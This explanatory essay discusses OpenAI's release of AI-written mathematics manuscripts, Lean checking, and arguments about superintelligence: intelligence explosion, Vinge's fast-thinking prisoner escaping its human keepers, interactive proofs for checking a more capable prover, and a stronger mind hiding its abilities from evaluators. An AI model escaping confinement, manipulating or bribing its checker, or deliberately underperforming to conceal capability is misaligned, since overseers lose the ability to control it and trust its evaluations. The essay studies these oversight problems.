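On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, that an unreleased model had largely written. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. An average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem about algebras of operators that had been open since the 1940s. The month before, OpenAI had announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for moving fluids always behave well. The model spent about 88 hours on it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving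 problems that stumped researchers*.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results also have a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that its own audit found the problems.

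Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he also expects errors, perhaps serious ones, in some of the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release hasn't endorsed the findings. A full review of the most famous claims could take months or years.

### Checked and understood

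A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about whether each step follows from the ones before. People still have to check that the statement proved in Lean means what they intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a famous unsolved problem. By mistake, she asks Lean to check that for every even number there are two primes whose sum is at least that large. This is easy to prove, because there is no largest prime. Lean would accept the proof, but the original problem would remain unsolved.

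Even when the statement is right, a reader may learn from the proof only that it is true. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, writes in ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague tried to read the paper solving one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he looked at did a better job of citing other mathematicians.

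People can also believe they understand a proof that is wrong, as mathematicians did when they trusted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem. But Lean has made it much more common for a proof to be checked without anyone understanding it, because a machine can now write a proof and Lean can check it without any person following the argument.

Lee also asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". GPT-5.6 Sol is weaker than the model that wrote the paper, so it is hard to tell whether it found a real mistake or failed to follow a correct argument. A person reading the work of a more capable mind would have the same difficulty. Lean is valuable partly because it can check whether a proof is correct without understanding it.

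The complaints so far aren't good evidence that these proofs are beyond human understanding. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and says that later releases should explain the results better. A badly written paper by a human would have confused Lee's colleague too. Mathematicians often need days to read another specialist's proof even when it is written clearly, and most of the complaints came within days of the release. The number of papers adds to the difficulty, but this is a practical limit and a fairly mild one. A mathematician who took a month over each manuscript would need 60 years to read them all, but 700 mathematicians could divide them up and finish in about a month.

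OpenAI's planned workshops and conferences on the results could produce better evidence. Mathematicians could use the method that Schut and colleagues used with the grandmasters. They would try a set of related problems, study the machine's proof of one, and then try others that need the same idea. If they did better, they would have learned something they could apply to new problems. If they did no better even after a year of clear explanations, that would be some evidence of closure, and Lean could confirm that the theorem they had failed to understand was true.

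## What follows for arguments about superintelligence

A mathematician who can't follow a machine's proof can try again next year, but people who worry about superintelligence usually have in mind cases where the machine would act before anyone had time to understand. Some of their arguments assume that it would understand things we never could. Others assume only that it would be faster than we are, or better at research, so they don't depend on whether Deutsch and Egan are right about what people can understand.

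### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good made the best-known of these arguments in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge).

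Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument in steps:

1. Someone will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be an AI more intelligent than any human.
3. Soon after that, there will be an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He allows that a disaster, or a decision to stop, could prevent any of this. The last step depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent than itself. The 49th successor is then more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, no machine will be more than about 21 percent more intelligent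 than the first.

Chalmers thinks this thesis is probably the most promising place to attack the argument. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who objects to the thesis. He supposes that the work of designing a mind grows with the square of that mind's intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as its human designers could then do twice as much work as they can, which is enough to design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or 70 percent as intelligent as the AI itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* replies that Naam holds the AI's resources fixed, when it could also use more computers and take longer. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky likewise says the main question is how much a machine gains by using its intelligence to improve itself.

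This dispute is about returns on research, and neither side needs to appeal to concepts that humans can't grasp. Chalmers shows that the argument requires only some ability that makes its holder better at building systems with that same ability. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject. In his example, if better programmers write programs that are better programmers still, programming ability will explode, and so will any kind of reasoning that improves along with it.

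Speed alone could produce something similar. Suppose that engineers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that human-level AIs take over the engineering. After the first two-year doubling, the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into four years, though the laws of physics would stop the process at some point. The resulting AIs would think much faster than the human engineers, but they would still think the same kinds of thoughts.

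Deutsch could therefore accept an intelligence explosion. If he is right about universality, later machines could not understand a wider range of things than the first, because the first could already understand everything that can be understood. They could still invent in a week what would take us centuries. Chalmers's comparison with the mouse does not require a wider range, because for the purposes of the argument he measures intelligence by what a system does. On Deutsch's view, a machine could be that far beyond us in its achievements and still be able to explain them all to a patient human.

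### Solutions that nobody would recognise

I. J. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Several writers have tried to work out how much of a smarter agent's behaviour people could guess.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, first considers a novice playing a strong chess program. She can't think of everything the program might do on the board, but she can be sure that it won't knock the board over. Yudkowsky then describes a stronger kind of unpredictability, in which the agent uses facts that we don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted to cool a house might think of running cold river water through it. An air conditioner instead heats a gas by compressing it, releases the heat outdoors, and then lets the fluid expand, which makes it colder than the room. If you showed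 her a sketch of one, she wouldn't see that it was a better answer, because she doesn't know that pressure affects temperature or that electricity could drive the compressor.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry on a reference website about AI, applies this to machines and says that we "might not recognize the AI's solution even if told about it in advance". This would be a serious problem for anyone whose job was to approve an AI's plans, because they could read every line of a plan and still not know what it would do.

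But the householder could have understood an air conditioner, even though she couldn't have foreseen or recognised it. She lacked facts, but her brain was much like ours, and a good teacher could probably have taught her the main idea in an afternoon. No teacher could do the same for a chimpanzee. A longer discussion of the same example, *strong uncontainability*, asks the further question of whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them.

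Only a "yes" to that question would require McGinn's closure or Yudkowsky's ladder. The air conditioner example supports neither. If anything, it supports Deutsch's view, because people with the same kind of brain went from having no idea of such a machine to mass-producing it.

Failing to predict an agent's exact actions doesn't depend on closure either. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the usual argument. If you could always predict the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it did by making that move yourself. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue can't predict it reliably. A club player can't reliably predict a grandmaster's moves either, but can often follow the grandmaster's explanation afterwards.

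A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* asks in a comment whether someone could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program on paper. In principle a person could, but Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second, so at one position a second she would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its play. Like Bostrom's poodles, she would also be carrying out the program's steps without knowing why the move was good.

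People can sometimes predict what a smarter agent will achieve even when they can't predict what it will do. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a probability of 5 percent. You would give the same probabilities for a program that picked its moves at random. Yet you would bet heavily on Deep Blue to win and on the random program to lose. If Deep Blue makes a bizarre move, you suspect that it has seen something you missed, while a bizarre move from the random program is probably a blunder. You can make these predictions because you know that Deep Blue is trying to win. An agent whose aims you didn't know would be much harder to predict.

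Unpredictability also depends on the subject. No opponent, however intelligent, can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses. According to *strong uncontainability*, we know the rules of chemistry well enough to be confident that no mind could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals. We understand human psychology much less well, and people have often been surprised by what influences them. A machine that could only talk to its keepers could therefore still surprise them in many ways.

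### Equal range and unequal power

Deutsch told Patel that artificial general intelligences would have the same range as humans. They could do science and art, fall in love, and be good or evil. By his definition, they would be people, and we could understand all of their concepts. Egan's view likewise allows for minds much faster than ours, but not for a superintelligence whose ideas we could never understand.

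If Deutsch and Egan are right, no machine will be permanently beyond our understanding in the way that we are beyond a dog's. Whether this makes us any safer depends on how long we have to catch up.

Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the masters outside the house, is a good test because the prisoner is only weakly superhuman, so both sides can understand the same things. Vinge was answering the engineer Eric Drexler, who had suggested that people could confine superhuman machines, or build rules into them, and then use their results safely. If the masters hold a one-hour meeting about security, the prisoner has 114 years to prepare for whatever they decide. Vinge thinks a human-like mind running at this speed would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than 57,000 years. The masters could understand any of the prisoner's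 escape plans if someone explained it and gave them long enough to study it, but the prisoner would have escaped by then.

Chess with a clock is a smaller version of the same thing. If two players are equally able but one has a second for each move and the other has eleven days, the player with less time is likely to lose, and may understand every move the winner made only after the game is over. The slow-motion replay that Aaronson describes in *The Singularity Is Far* would likewise come too late to change what happened. Egan made an exception for events that need a response in real time, and wars, markets and attacks on computer networks are all events of that kind.

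Deutsch would answer that we can use the same technology to speed ourselves up, but this works only if we get it soon enough. At Aaronson's figure of ten thousand times human speed, a one-month head start gives a machine the equivalent of more than 800 years of human thinking. Patel also doubts that people can expand the speed and memory of human brains as easily as Deutsch suggests. Chalmers expects improved brains to play a part early in an intelligence explosion, but thinks that those with a biological core would eventually fall behind, because living tissue limits their speed and perhaps the way they can think. Bostrom's indirect reach also has a timing problem, because what we could do eventually doesn't help us with something that happens before then.

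An opponent doesn't have to be faster to win. *strong uncontainability* points out that the tenth century couldn't have contained the twentieth, although people in both centuries belonged to the same species. A tenth-century army could have learned to make machine guns, but it would still have lost to an army that already had them.

Computer science offers another kind of reassurance, because some problems would be hard for any machine. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's reply that robots wouldn't have to solve the hardest problems quickly to defeat humanity, and would only need better rules of thumb than the ones we got from evolution. The essay adds that small advantages can build up. If two companies start with equal profits and one's grow by 1 percent a week more than the other's, they will be nearly three times as large after two years.

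Universality also doesn't imply that an artificial mind would have good intentions. The artificial people Deutsch describes could be evil as well as good, and humans have always been a danger to one another despite having much the same kind of mind.

The dispute affects what people could usefully do about a more capable machine. If we are only slower than the machine, anything that slows it down or gives the people overseeing it more time should help them understand what it is doing. For instance, they could insist on a month between a proposal and a decision, and spend it asking questions. If we could never understand some of the machine's ideas, the extra month would not help with those, and the overseers would need a way to check the machine's work without understanding it.

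### The colour-blind examiner

Good's condition was that the machine should tell us how to control it. We would then have to decide whether to believe it. Computer scientists have found that we can sometimes check a claim made by someone far more capable, even if that person may be lying.

A colour-blind examiner has two balls, one red and one green, that look identical to him. A woman with normal sight says they are different colours. He shows her one of the balls, puts both behind his back, and tosses a coin out of her sight to decide whether to switch them. Then he shows her a ball and asks whether it is the same one. She will always be right if the colours differ, but if the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right about half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the examiner can be almost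 certain that the balls are different, although he still can't see any difference and doesn't know which is red.

The same game works in mathematics. Suppose two networks each have 20 numbered points, with lines joining some of them, and a powerful computer reports that the networks differ by more than the numbering of their points. There are more than two billion billion ways to match up the points. Instead of trying them all, the examiner secretly picks one of the networks, renumbers its points at random, and asks the computer which network the renumbered one came from. If the two were the same network, the computer would have only an even chance of answering correctly.

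Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff defined interactive proofs of this kind in 1985. The checker is honest, has limited time and can make random choices. The prover has unlimited computing power, and the checker doesn't have to trust it. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true statement in the subject, and no prover may convince the checker of a false one, except with a very small probability.

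In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that these checkers can verify the answer to any problem that a machine could solve, however long it took, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. For example, a prover could convince a checker that the first player can force a win from some position in Hex on an enormous board, even if the checker plays Hex badly.

The proof relies on a way of checking sums. Suppose the list 3, 5, 2, 4, which adds up to 14, is far too long for the checker to add, and a lying prover says the total is 15. The checker asks for the totals of the two halves. The true totals are 8 and 6, so the prover has to lie about at least one of them, and says 8 and 7. The checker then picks a random number, say 10, and combines the halves into a list half as long. Each new entry is a number from the first half plus 10 times the result of subtracting it from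 its partner in the second half. The new entries are 3 + 10 × (2 − 3) = −7 and 5 + 10 × (4 − 5) = −5, which add up to −12. But by the prover's figures, the new total should be 8 + 10 × (7 − 8) = −2, so the prover now has to defend another false total.

The lie would have disappeared only if the checker had happened to pick 0. In general, at most one random number can save the prover in each round, because two different straight lines cross at most once. The list gets shorter every time, until the checker has to work out only one number for herself. A list of 10³⁰ numbers takes about 100 rounds. If she picks from a million random numbers each time, a false total will get past her less than once in 10,000 attempts. (To work out the last number quickly, she needs a suitable formula for the list, and much of the full proof goes into finding one.)

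### What a checker still has to know

A checker doesn't have to understand why a claim is true. In a zero-knowledge proof, she learns only that it is true. Checking of this kind would therefore be useful whichever of the four positions is right. Even minds that are closed in McGinn's sense could do it, as mathematicians do when they use Lean to confirm an AI's proof that none of them has followed.

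But the theorem's assumptions might not hold with a real superintelligence. The prover must not be able to predict the checker's random choices or interfere with her in other ways, such as by bribing her. It may also need far more computing power to prove its claim in this form than to find the answer, so an honest machine might be right but unable to convince anyone. Almost all theorists believe that some of the problems in Shamir's theorem are much too hard for the checker to solve alone, but nobody has proved it.

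Most importantly, the claim has to be an exact statement that the checker understands, such as "The first player can force a win." The claim "This plan will cool your house and do no harm" isn't exact enough, because nobody has defined harm precisely. The eleventh-century householder could test part of this claim by switching on the air conditioner and feeling the cold air, but she wouldn't learn whether the gas inside it would damage the atmosphere, and she wouldn't think to ask.

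A stronger mind can also hide what it can do. The ball game works because the woman wants to show that she can tell the balls apart. If she wanted to seem colour-blind, she could answer at random, and the examiner couldn't tell. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that this is a general limit on evaluation. An evaluator can establish that another agent sees a difference, because an agent that doesn't see it can't keep giving the right answers. But the evaluator can't establish that the agent sees no difference, because an agent that knows how its evaluator perceives things can pretend to perceive no more. Tests can therefore establish a minimum for a machine's capability, but not a maximum.

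Most of the work people now accept from AI comes with no formal proof, so they have to judge it as best they can. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), a pilot study of about 23 people, found that participants were more likely to believe that ChatGPT's answer was correct than to say they could prove it. Their confidence that they could prove it also tended to fall as the problems became more complex. The study is tiny and relies on self-reports, and Keil's work on helicopters and bicycles suggests that participants may have overestimated even their ability to check the answers.

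People already make decisions about AI work that they couldn't have done themselves. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), participants reported on 455 tasks they had completed with AI. For 151 of these, they said they couldn't have done their own part without it. A human still chose the final goal in 144 of those 151. But choosing a goal is easier than judging whether the work achieves it, and the reports don't show how well participants judged the work.
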